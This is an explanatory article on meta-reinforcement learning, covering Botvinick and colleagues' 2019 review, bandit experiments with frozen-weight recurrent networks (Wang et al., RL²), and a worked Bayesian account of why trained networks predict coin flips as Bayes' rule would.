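# Meta-learning as an account of fast learning from slow reinforcement learning (Botvinick and colleagues, 2019)

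## Why deep reinforcement learning looked too slow, and the 2019 answer

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is the process by which experience of many tasks makes a learner faster at the next one. Psychologists have studied it in animals since the 1940s, and machine-learning researchers now train artificial neural networks to do it. Critics of deep reinforcement learning thought it needed far too much practice to teach us anything about people. *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019), written by a group based mainly at the AI company DeepMind, argued in response that this slow learning can produce a fast kind through meta-learning, and that something similar may happen in the brain.

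### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent (an animal, a person or a program) learns from reward, without anyone showing it the correct action. In each state, it acts, may receive a reward, and moves to a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. To find one, many agents estimate value, which is the total reward to expect from a given state onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. In backgammon, where the only reward is for winning, the value of a position is the chance of winning from it.

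Value estimates improve through the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or now expected and the reward expected before. Write V(s) for the estimated value of the current state, r for the reward that follows, and s′ for the next state. The error is then

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. The agent shifts its old estimate by a fraction α of the error: V(s) ← V(s) + αδ. Suppose a state with an estimated value of 0.5 leads, without any reward, to a state with a value of 0.8. With γ = 1 the error is 0.3, and with α = 0.1 the estimate creeps up to 0.53.

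An agent that chooses by stored values like these is model-free. A model-based agent uses knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes, so it can work out a new route when the usual road is closed. A model-free agent has to try the closed road a few times before it learns to avoid it.

A table of values works for a small problem. But a video game almost never shows the same screen twice, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply what it has learned from one screen to similar ones. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. Each unit multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the results, and passes on a non-linear function of the total. Training calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error,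 then changes the weight slightly in that direction.

A network's activations, meaning the momentary activity of its units, change with every input while its weights stay fixed. A recurrent network passes its activations from one time step to the next, so this activity (its hidden state) carries a memory of what has happened. Such a network can therefore hold information in both its weights and its activations.

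*Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) traces the combination of neural networks and reward learning to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that used prediction errors to adjust its weights. In other applications, learning tended to collapse or stall. The combination became reliable only in 2013, with the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games.

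### The complaint

DQN trained on 49 Atari games and reached human level or better on 29 of them. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) examined how much practice that had taken. Their main example was Frostbite, in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo. DQN played for about 924 hours and scored less than 10% as much as a professional gamer who had practiced for about two. Later versions closed most of the gap, but slowly. One scored below 3.5% of the gamer's total after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random button-pressing. It reached 46% after 231 hours and eventually 83%.

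Ordinary players need even less time than the professional. For *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to play one of four games that was new to them. On three of the four, players reached the professional's level within 15 minutes. The comparison slightly favors people because the human curves plot each player's best score so far, which can only rise, but this can't explain a gap between minutes and hundreds of hours. As Tsividis and colleagues point out, people also start with a working visual system, whereas the network has to learn to see. That head start might explain much of the gap.

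Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten concerns about neural networks in general, starting with their need for large amounts of data. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can say at once whether they have one. The networks of the time had no comparable way to learn an abstraction from a definition. To psychologists, this seemed to show that people learn differently from these systems. Botvinick (2018), in *Reinforcement learning*, a talk given the year before the review, summed up the objection as deep reinforcement learning being "much, much too slow".

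The complaint that deep reinforcement learning is too slow still holds for networks that learn each game from scratch. *Language and Experience* (2025) gave people and programs ten unfamiliar games, with ten lives for each. The median participant solved nine of the games, while a descendant of DQN did not finish any level.

A reviewer of the paper by Lake and colleagues argued that the comparison was unfair. People meet each new game after years of related problems, the reviewer said, so people and deep reinforcement learning systems are solving different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point. People never start from scratch, they said, and a model of human learning has to explain what people bring to a new task and where they got it.

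An experiment by Tsividis and colleagues suggests what people bring to a new game. Blurring Frostbite's birds and fish into unrecognizable blobs made no detectable difference to first-game scores, which averaged 417 points with the blurred screen and 356 with the normal one. Both averages are imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reading the instruction manual first raised the average to 1,848, and watching someone else play for a minute and a half raised it to 1,144. Knowing about fish therefore seems to matter much less than having a general idea of how games work that new information can fit into.

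### Two causes of slowness

In their 2019 review, Botvinick and colleagues agree that the first wave of deep reinforcement learning was too slow. They attribute this to small weight changes and weak inductive bias.

Weight changes have to be small because the network uses the same weights in every situation. A change large enough for it to learn from one fatal jump would also disturb its behaviour on every other screen and could erase earlier learning, which is called catastrophic interference. Small changes also help the network generalise, but they mean that any single event, however informative, barely alters its behaviour.

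Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to favour some hypotheses before it has seen the data. A prior is an inductive bias expressed as probabilities. A generic neural network has many weights and can fit almost any pattern, so it starts with few useful assumptions and needs a lot of data to compensate.

For example, suppose there are eight boxes, numbered 1 to 8, each of which may hold a coin. A learner who assumes nothing faces 2⁸ = 256 possible arrangements and must open every box, because the first seven reveal nothing about the eighth. If the learner instead assumes that all the boxes above some cut-off hold coins and the rest are empty, only nine arrangements are possible. The learner can then find the right one in at most four openings by always opening a box near the middle of the range still in doubt. A learner who is certain that the coins are either in all the odd boxes or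 in all the even ones needs to open only one.

But suppose the only coin is in box 3. The odd-or-even learner opens box 3, finds the coin, concludes that the odd boxes hold coins, and then finds boxes 1, 5 and 7 empty. More data won't help, because the true arrangement was never among its hypotheses. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if it is true, so a prior of zero stays zero whatever the learner finds. The learner who assumed nothing still gets the right answer at the eighth box.

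Statisticians know this as the bias-variance trade-off. For predictions scored by squared error,

expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias here measures how far the learner's average answer, over many possible samples of data, lies from the truth. Variance measures how much the answer changes from one sample to the next. Flexible learners tend to have low bias and high variance, so they need a lot of data to give stable answers. Botvinick and colleagues use "variance" more loosely, for the range of patterns that a learner can master. Bias in the statistical sense is also easily confused with inductive bias, which refers to the assumptions a learner brings to the data. An inductive bias that happens to be true reduces the variance and adds no systematic error. For example, assuming a cut-off does no harm if there really is one. A learner can therefore be both fast and accurate if its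 assumptions fit the world, but such assumptions are hard to find.

### A remedy for each

In the review, the remedy for small weight changes is episodic memory. The system records individual events and, in a new situation, favours whatever worked in the most similar past ones, so a single event can influence the very next decision. This requires a good measure of similarity. Two Frostbite screens may differ in a thousand pixels and call for the same jump, while a difference of a handful of pixels may be the bear and call for a different action. The network therefore has to learn to represent screens so that those calling for the same action look alike, and it learns this through slow weight changes.

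The remedy for weak inductive bias is to learn the assumptions from experience. Someone with a new smartphone doesn't consider every possible theory of how it works, because experience with earlier phones has narrowed the possibilities. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) gives a recurrent network the same kind of experience. The network works for a while on a task drawn from a task distribution, which is a family of related tasks that each occur with some frequency. Training adjusts the network's weights slightly to increase reward, then repeats the process with another task.

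The weights change too slowly to solve any one task, and the details of that task are useless in the next, so the weights accumulate what the tasks have in common. The network has to hold the details of the current task, such as which lever currently gives reward, in its activations, and training favors any change to the weights that makes the activations track those details better. After enough tasks, the network's activity amounts to a learning procedure in its own right. The slow adjustment of the weights over many tasks is the outer loop, and the fast learning in the activations within a task is the inner loop. In meta-RL, both loops learn from reward.

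If this account is right, a trained network should still improve at a new task from the same family when its weights are frozen, because the learning happens in its activations. Botvinick and colleagues report that networks do this on simple gambling problems. They also connect meta-RL with Harry Harlow's experiments, in which monkeys came to learn new problems in a single trial, and with a theory in which the chemical messenger dopamine slowly trains the brain's prefrontal cortex.

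The inner loop can differ from the outer loop that produced it. It can also outperform the outer loop, because it starts with assumptions that suit the tasks.

Both remedies lead to the review's central claim that fast learning depends on slow learning. In meta-RL, slow learning produces expectations about tasks, and in episodic memory it determines which situations are treated as alike, which is also an inductive bias. The small weight changes that made the first systems slow therefore also help produce the assumptions that make later learning fast.

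Meta-RL works as a reply to the critics, with one qualification. It still requires an enormous amount of practice, but most of that happens in advance, so each new task needs little. Counting only the practice on the new task is fair only if people's years of earlier experience are also counted as part of their training, as the reviewer of Lake and colleagues had asked.

The review goes further and claims that fast learning "necessarily relies on slow learning". *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible counterexample. It compared people with several programs on unfamiliar grid-based video games, measuring how far each program's distribution of steps to a first win was from the human distribution, with zero meaning a perfect match. Two deep reinforcement learning agents scored 3.07 and 3.22. A program with no slow training scored 0.49. It had a hand-written vocabulary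 of possible game rules and only had to infer which ones applied. One can answer that its programmers did the slow learning for it, and the review does count hand-built assumptions as a legitimate kind of bias. But then "necessarily" means only that good assumptions have to come from somewhere, which is a much less interesting claim and hard to dispute.

### Evolution as the slowest loop

Engineers often build assumptions into learning systems. Convolutional networks, which set off the revival of neural networks in image recognition, are wired to treat an object as the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Episodic memory systems assume that similar situations call for similar actions. In animals, Botvinick and colleagues attribute this role to evolution. They describe a cascade of learning processes that runs "from millennia to milliseconds", with evolution as the slowest process.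 Evolution shapes the brain's architecture and learning rules, which contain biases that speed up learning within a lifetime. Lifetime learning then adds biases that speed up learning in the task at hand.

If the review is right, evolution should have produced a learner that exploits the regularities of the environments where brains evolved and might do badly elsewhere, rather than an all-purpose one. The review offers the cascade as a perspective and points to AI work on evolving network designs and reward functions, but it doesn't test the idea on any animal.

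Botvinick and colleagues do not present the outlook as wholly new. Harlow introduced the phrase "learning to learn" in 1949, and they acknowledge that hierarchical Bayesian models had long expressed closely related ideas in terms of probability. An ordinary Bayesian learner begins with a prior and updates it, while a hierarchical one also learns the prior from many tasks. Someone who has emptied twenty bags of marbles, and found each bag to be all one colour, will expect the next bag to be all red after drawing a single red marble from it. What the person has learned about bags in general corresponds to the outer loop, and the conclusion about this bag corresponds to the inner one. Meta-RL contributes a mechanism by which training on reward can produce a process that serves the same function, without anyone writing down the hypotheses or programming the calculation.

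The critics partly agreed with this position. Lake and colleagues had listed learning to learn among the ingredients of human-like intelligence, alongside intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and causal models. They accepted that networks might learn such biases from related tasks as well as have them built in. The two sides still disagree about how much a fairly generic network can learn from the right sequence of tasks.

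### What the review left open

Botvinick and colleagues asked whether their methods would scale to environments as rich as the ones people handle, and what training that would take. Networks have since become very quick learners in unfamiliar games, in a somewhat different way. In the comparison by Botos and colleagues, the program closest to people in its speed of discovery was a large language model trained to reason in writing before it acts. It scored 0.28, and its weights did not change during play. But the eight models of this kind solved between 11% and 65% of the levels, while people solved 75%.

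A stronger result came in September 2026 on the novel games introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which measures action efficiency, the number of moves needed to solve an environment on first contact. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% overall when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the test set-up also preserved its reasoning between moves. These models also had long, slow training before they learned quickly, but most of it was on text, which is very different from the neatly defined families of reward tasks in the 2019 proposal.

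The review's other open questions are more about people than machines. One is whether human fast learning relies on mechanisms like these, and whether anything in the brain serves the same function as gradual weight adjustment. Another is which inductive biases matter most in the world people live in, and how many of them come from evolution rather than experience. A third is what guides people's exploration, since they seek out information instead of waiting for it.

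## Two-armed bandits: a network that learns after its weights are fixed

Two groups working in parallel tested whether a network can still learn once its weights stop changing. One, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016, *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*), was based mainly at DeepMind and included Botvinick. The other, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016, *RL²*), worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and the AI company OpenAI. Each group trained a recurrent network on a long series of small gambling problems, froze its weights, and found that it still learned when given new problems.

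### The problem and the network

In a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, a player chooses repeatedly among k levers, or arms. Arm i gives a reward of 1 with probability pᵢ and otherwise gives nothing. The probabilities are fixed, but the player doesn't know them and has a limited number of pulls. On each pull, the player can either choose the arm that looks best so far (exploitation) or try another arm to learn more about it (exploration). Exploration may reduce reward now but increase it later. Nothing the player does changes the arms, so a bandit isolates this trade-off from most other difficulties of reinforcement learning.

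At each step t, the network computes a new hidden state h from the previous one and three inputs:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the current observation, aₜ₋₁ the last action and rₜ₋₁ the last reward. The weights determine the function f. Further weights turn hₜ into two outputs: a policy π(a | hₜ), which gives the probability of choosing each arm, and an estimate of value, V(hₜ). A bandit offers nothing to look at, so Wang and colleagues supplied the number of the current pull instead. With this input, the network can learn to explore less as the end approaches.

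Their network had 48 long short-term memory (LSTM) units. An ordinary recurrent unit recomputes its activity at every step, so it has difficulty retaining information for long. An LSTM unit copies its contents forward by default, and learned gates control when it takes in new information, clears old information or outputs its contents.

In most reinforcement learning, the reward goes only to the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Here the network must also receive it as an input, because once the weights are fixed, only the hidden state can record which arm has produced rewards. The network also needs its last action as an input. It outputs probabilities, and a random draw then picks the arm, so without that input the network would have no record of which arm the reward came from. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input and kept the others, performance fell to chance on all the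 bandit tasks.

The hidden state also has to last from one pull to the next. If the experimenter cleared it after every pull, the network could still react to the last outcome, for example by repeating an arm that paid and leaving one that didn't. With arms that pay 25% and 75% of the time, this rule picks the better arm on 75% of pulls and earns 0.625 per pull. Random choice earns 0.5, and always choosing the better arm earns 0.75. Getting from 0.625 to near 0.75 takes a memory of many pulls. That memory would be misleading in the next problem, whose arms are unrelated to the last pair, so both groups reset the hidden state between problems.

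### What the slow weights can learn

Training adjusts the weights, written together as θ, to maximise the expected reward averaged over tasks:

J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], with each task m drawn from the distribution D.

T is the number of pulls in a task, and E stands for the average over tasks and over the luck within each one.

In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues drew the two arms' reward probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each arm is therefore better in half of the problems, so a fixed preference for either earns 0.5 per pull on average, the same as guessing. Over many problems, weight changes that favor the left arm cancel those that favor the right. Changes that help in both cases accumulate, such as one that makes the hidden state track which arm has been giving rewards and the policy choose that arm. Always choosing the better arm would earn an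 average of about 67 points per problem, compared with 50 for a fixed preference.

The full procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a new pair of reward probabilities and reset the hidden state.
2. Feed the network its last action, its last reward and the number of the pull, and draw an arm from the probabilities it outputs.
3. Pay 1 or 0 according to that arm's probability. Go back to step 2 until the network has made 100 pulls.
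4. For each pull, compare the discounted reward that followed, Rₜ, with the value the network had estimated: δₜ = Rₜ − V(hₜ). This is the reward prediction error, stretched over many steps.
5. Change the weights slightly, so that choices with a positive error become more probable in similar hidden states, choices with a negative error become less probable, and the value estimates become more accurate. A bonus for unpredictable choices keeps the network from settling too early, and shrinks to zero over the course of training.
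6. Repeat from step 1 for 20,000 problems.
7. Set the learning rate to zero and run steps 1 to 3 on 300 new problems.

Because Rₜ includes later rewards, an early pull that reveals the better arm gets some of the credit for them. The calculation in step 5 also runs backward through time. The hidden state at pull 30 depends on how the network processed the first 29 outcomes, so training adjusts what it retains from each of them.

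Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested which of these ingredients exploration depends on. They used three-armed bandits and a transformer, a network that rereads its recent inputs instead of carrying a hidden state. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and a player who knows the best arm scores 1, their agent scored 0.70 when the same arms lasted for 30 rounds on average. With new arms after every round it scored 0.04, indistinguishable from chance, and shrinking its memory to a few rounds also reduced its score to chance. Credit for later rewards mattered less than they had expected. Agents trained only on the current round's reward still explored, varying their choices at first and settling down as evidence came in. But in a grid world where the agent had to find its way to a goal, removing that credit lowered the score from 0.67 to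 0.41.

### One problem, pull by pull

In this example, a network with frozen weights faces a new problem in which the left arm gives a reward 25% of the time and the right arm 75% of the time. The outcomes below are invented to show how the network learns.

On pull 1, the hidden state is in its starting pattern, there is no previous action or reward to input, and the two arms are about equally probable. The network samples left and gets a reward of 0. On pull 2, the inputs "left" and 0 move the hidden state to a new pattern, which the same fixed weights turn into a higher probability for right. The network samples right and gets a reward of 1. On pull 3, the inputs "right" and 1 move the hidden state further in the same direction, and the network samples right again and gets another reward of 1.

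On pull 4, right pays nothing. A rule based only on the last outcome would now switch to left. The network's hidden state also reflects the two earlier successes, so right becomes somewhat less probable on pull 5 but remains more probable than left. One failure is weak evidence against left, and the network may well choose it again on pull 6 or 7. As the outcomes accumulate, the probability of choosing right approaches 1. After pull 100 the experimenter resets the hidden state. Because the weights have not changed, the network starts the next problem exactly as it started this one.

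Real episodes look much like this. In their 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex, Wang and Kurth-Nelson plotted the choices of a frozen network on many such problems. The network moved from trying both arms to favouring the better one. It did so more slowly when the arms paid out on 60% and 40% of pulls than when they paid out on 75% and 25%, which makes sense because closer arms take more pulls to tell apart. Nobody programmed this difference. Wang and colleagues describe the inner procedure as emerging from the set-up, though some have criticised that description.

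### Against the standard methods

Mathematicians have studied bandits for decades, so the networks had strong competition. The usual score is regret, the expected reward lost by pulling arms other than the best one. If μ* is the expected reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) that of the arm chosen on pull t, the regret after T pulls is

R_T = Σₜ [μ* − μ(aₜ)].

If the arms have reward probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret. Choosing at random means pulling the worse arm about 50 times in 100, for a total regret of about 25.

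Both groups compared their networks with three methods in particular:

- Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods add a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and pull the arm with the highest total. In the version that Duan and colleagues used, the bonus is c√(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times the player has pulled that arm and c is adjustable. With c = 1, on pull 51, an arm that averages 0.6 over 40 pulls scores 1.04. An arm that averages 0.4 over 10 pulls scores 1.29, so the method tries the second one.
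- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payoff. It draws one plausible payoff per arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Arms that the player knows little about sometimes draw high, which gives them a chance.
- The Gittins index rates each arm by the guaranteed payment per pull that would be exactly as attractive as the option to keep playing that arm. The rating counts what the player might learn as well as the likely reward, and the player pulls the arm with the highest index.

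When the arms were independent, Wang and colleagues' network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling and higher regret than the Gittins index. This result is close to a best case, because the group tried 100 random combinations of learning rate and discount and averaged the top five. But they picked those five on one half of the test problems and reported results on the other half, so lucky selection alone doesn't explain the ranking.

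Duan and colleagues varied the number of arms and pulls. They called their method RL² because it uses one reinforcement learning algorithm to learn another. Their network had 256 gated recurrent units, which are similar to LSTM units but simpler. The table shows the total reward, averaged over 1,000 problems, in five of their nine settings.

| Pulls | Arms | Random | Thompson | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
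|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The ten-pull problems are a weak test, because a player who always pulls the arm with the best average so far also scores 6.6. The 100-pull problems are a better test, and there RL² matches the best hand-designed methods. It can even score slightly higher than the Gittins index, which people often describe as optimal. As Duan and colleagues note, the index is optimal when the game goes on forever and later rewards count for less (Wang and colleagues describe it as optimal for a fixed number of pulls). Duan and colleagues also had to approximate the index. For both reasons, another method can do somewhat better than the index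 in a short game.

RL² does worse than the Gittins method with 50 arms and 500 pulls. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it then performed as well as that method. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but training on reward had failed to find it. For the 2019 argument, this means that slow learning can limit how good the fast learner gets.

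Wang and colleagues' network made two million pulls in training before it could master a new pair of arms within 100 pulls.

### Small decision problems and mazes

In a bandit, actions have no lasting effects. Duan and colleagues next tried random decision problems with ten states and five actions, in which each action also influences the next state. The network played each problem for a number of ten-step episodes. The problem stayed the same across these episodes, so the hidden state carried over, and an extra input marked the end of each episode. With ten episodes per problem, RL² collected 156 points on average, while the best standard method collected 150 and choosing at random collected 100. With 100 episodes, RL² collected 1,914 points and the best standard method 1,974. Duan and colleagues think RL²'s advantage with ten episodes comes from exploiting sooner. Ten episodes are too few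 to learn how the whole problem works, and a network trained for that length can learn to exploit what it has found instead of trying to learn the rest.

In the hardest test, the network received images from inside a maze and had to find a target, with a small penalty for every step. It trained on 1,000 arrangements of walls and targets, with two attempts at each. On 1,000 new small mazes, its successful routes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, so it was using what it had learned on the first. In larger mazes than it had trained on, the average fell from 180 steps to 152.

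The results are good but have clear flaws. The network sometimes lost track of the target and searched for it again. In the larger mazes, the second route was longer than the first 29% of the time. On third and later attempts, which the network had never had in training, the routes in small mazes grew slightly longer again. The figures come from the best of several training runs, and results varied greatly between runs.

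Wang and colleagues point to a similar result from other DeepMind researchers, who had not presented it as meta-learning. Their network took about 100 steps to find a hidden goal in a maze for the first time and about 30 to return to it. A network without memory showed no such improvement.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied the hidden state of networks trained this way on mazes and video games. Once a network had adapted to a new maze, its hidden state settled into a loop that it completed once per attempt, although nothing reset it between attempts. When the researchers disturbed the hidden state, it returned to the same loop. This suggests that activations can hold a solution quite stably, as they would need to in order to replace weight changes.

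In their survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) report that RL², which uses this approach, is close to optimal on simple bandits. They also report that it does poorly on several benchmarks of simulated walking and robot manipulation, where it improves a little and then stalls.

### The same network with a different past

So far the networks have roughly matched hand-designed methods. This shows that a network can learn with frozen weights, but not that its learning reflects assumptions drawn from its training tasks, because independent arms and random decision problems have little structure to exploit. Wang and colleagues were more interested in structured tasks.

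The researchers trained the same kind of network on pairs of arms whose reward probabilities always sum to one. If the left arm gives a reward 80% of the time, the right arm gives one 20% of the time. Every pull therefore provides information about both arms, and a failure on the left is as good a sign for the right arm as a success on the right. Training on independent arms gives a network no basis for this inference, because one arm's reward probability is unrelated to the other's.

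In the clearest comparison, Wang and Kurth-Nelson tested both networks on arms that pay 25% and 75% of the time. The network trained on arms whose payout probabilities sum to one identified the better arm faster and had lower regret. Both networks had the same design, outer learning algorithm and test, and neither could change its weights, so the difference must come from the tasks they were trained on. It is also in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts.

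The test does favour the second network, since the two probabilities sum to one, as its training had led it to assume. Wang and colleagues also tested the networks on independent arms, where every network trained on sum-to-one arms did worse than the network trained on independent ones. This could happen if, for example, the arms give a reward 80% and 90% of the time and a network trained on sum-to-one arms starts with the 80% arm. It would treat a run of successes there as evidence that the other arm is bad, and might never find out that the other arm is better. The odd-or-even boxes involve the same trade-off, but here the network learned the assumption in training instead of having it written in by a person.

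The networks could also solve problems they had not seen in training. Wang and colleagues trained some on easy pairs of arms (10% and 90%), some on medium pairs (25% and 75%) and some on hard pairs (40% and 60%). Networks trained on easy or medium pairs did well across the whole range of arms whose reward probabilities sum to one. On hard pairs, they did as well as the network trained on hard pairs, or slightly better. Training on hard pairs alone transferred poorly, possibly because rewards from such similar arms are mostly noise and give the network little to learn from.

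In these problems a network can benefit from the structure while always pulling the arm that looks best. In another experiment, with eleven arms and only five pulls, it had to give up immediate reward for information. One of the first ten arms, the target, gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh arm never gave more than 1, but the size of its reward identified the target, so 0.3 meant arm 3. Pulling the eleventh arm first earns 0.55 on average, while a random guess among the other ten earns 1.4. Over all five pulls, however, starting with the eleventh arm and then pulling the target four times earns an average of 20.55, compared with 11 for trying the ten arms in turn until the target appears and then staying with it.

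The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the target. Thompson sampling, even with the correct prior, searched among the ten arms, because it only pulls arms that might be the best and the eleventh never is. The network had learned a very good exploration strategy specific to this family of tasks.

The researchers had made this easier, however, by giving the network a separate input unit for each possible reward. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, tried a similar task without that help. Their RL² network learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use the information it gained. The network learned the optimal strategy when they trained part of it to predict upcoming observations and rewards, instead of training that part on reward. On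 an ordinary two-armed bandit, both versions came close to the best possible score. Reward can therefore be enough to train a fast learner on simple tasks but too weak a signal when the useful information is harder to decode.

### Learning with fixed weights before 2016

The idea that a network could learn without changing its weights was already more than 25 years old. Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate most of the learning algorithms then in use. *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (Younger, Conwell and Cotter, 1999) presented a method for designing such networks. The weights encode a learning algorithm, and signals circulating in loops store what the network learns.

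In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and two of these researchers, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell, used training to find the algorithm. According to Wang and colleagues, the three trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks with the standard technique for supervised learning, in which the network is given the correct answers. At each step it received a new question together with the correct answer to the previous one. It became faster at learning new tasks, and after enough training it could learn them with its weights held constant.

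In a companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) reasoned that a recurrent network with random weights is already a learner, just "a very inefficient learning machine", and that training can improve it. They trained one network on the 16 possible rules that turn two yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output, such as "and" and "or". It could then learn whichever rule came next from about ten examples. Another network learned a new quadratic function of two variables, with six unknown coefficients, from about 35 examples. Of the recurrent designs they tried, only the LSTM fully succeeded. They found a four-digit binary code for the 16 rules in the first network's memory cells, so its activity encoded which task it was in.

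The 2016 papers gave the network its last action and the resulting reward instead of the correct answer, and trained the weights by reinforcement learning. This makes the inner problem harder in a way that matters for people and animals. A supervised learner receives the right answer whatever it guessed, but a bandit player finds out only about the arm it pulled. What the network can learn therefore depends on what it chooses to do, so it has to learn how to explore as well as how to draw conclusions.

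## Coin flips: the trained network as a Bayesian learner

The network trained on arms whose payout probabilities sum to one treated a failure on the left as evidence that the right arm was more likely to pay out. The same inference follows from Bayes' rule, but nobody had programmed the rule into the network. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains why this happens. The DeepMind report, which first appeared in 2019 and was coauthored by Botvinick, argues that a learner with memory gets the best possible average score over a family of tasks by behaving as if it applied Bayes' rule to that family. The argument is easiest to follow for a learner that only makes predictions.

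### Why the best prediction is the Bayesian one

An experimenter picks a coin whose probability of heads, θ, comes from a prior p(θ), and flips it several times. Before each flip, a recurrent network outputs a probability q that the coin will land heads. Its input includes the earlier flips but never θ. Its loss is −log q if the coin lands heads and −log(1 − q) if it lands tails, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. With base-2 logarithms, a prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.32 bits if the coin lands heads and 2.32 bits if it lands tails. After the last flip, the experimenter resets the network's hidden state and picks another coin. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over many coins.

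Now take all the training sequences that begin with the same flips, h. The network starts each of them in the same state and receives the same inputs, so it has to make the same prediction q for all of them, whichever coin is behind each one. If a fraction m of these sequences continue with heads, the average loss on the next flip is

L(q) = −m log q − (1 − m) log(1 − q).

Its slope, using natural logarithms, is −m/q + (1 − m)/(1 − q), which is zero only at the minimum, q = m. The best prediction is therefore the actual frequency of heads among sequences that began this way.

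That frequency depends on which coins are behind those sequences. A coin that readily produces h turns up among them more often than in the prior, in proportion to P(h | θ), the probability that it produces h. The share of each coin is therefore

p(θ | h) = p(θ) P(h | θ) / P(h),

where P(h) is the sum of p(θ) P(h | θ) over all coins. This is Bayes' rule. Each coin lands heads next with probability θ, so

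m = Σ_θ p(θ | h) θ.

Statisticians call m the posterior predictive probability. It is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, each weighted by that hypothesis's probability given the evidence. The same reasoning applies to every possible h, so a predictor that minimises the total loss makes the Bayesian prediction at every step.

Among training sequences that begin the same way, the continuations already occur in the proportions given by Bayes' rule, so the network doesn't have to represent a hypothesis or multiply a prior by a likelihood. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered", and *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) uses the term to define a class of transformers by how they were trained.

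The derivation also shows how to measure a network that falls short. The extra loss from predicting q instead of m is

L(q) − L(m) = m log(m/q) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/(1 − q)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) calls a trained model's shortfall from the Bayesian predictor its "Bayes gap".

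### Three heads in a row

Suppose a coin lands heads three times. How likely is a fourth head? The answer depends on the coins the learner has met before.

Suppose half of all coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. If 1,000 coins of each kind are flipped three times, about 729 of the first kind will land heads every time (0.9³ = 0.729), but only about one of the second. About 656 of these 730 coins will land heads again on a fourth flip, so after three heads the right prediction for another head is about 0.90.

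The calculation is even simpler if every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This uniform prior is Beta(1,1), a Beta distribution with parameters α = 1 and β = 1. Each head adds one to α, each tail adds one to β, and the predicted chance of heads is α/(α + β), so three heads give 4/5, or 0.80. A Beta(50,50) prior describes coins that are nearly fair, about 95% of them with a θ between 0.4 and 0.6. With this prior, three heads give 53/103, or 0.51.

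| Coins in training | Before any flips | After three heads | After two heads and a tail | After ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ is 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| θ uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| θ from Beta(50,50) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

All three learners start from the same prediction but differ in how much each flip changes it, and each is right about the coins it trained on. The learner trained on two kinds of coin is almost certain which kind it has after three flips, because there are only two possibilities. The learner trained on nearly fair coins barely changes its prediction, since three heads in a row from those coins are mostly luck.

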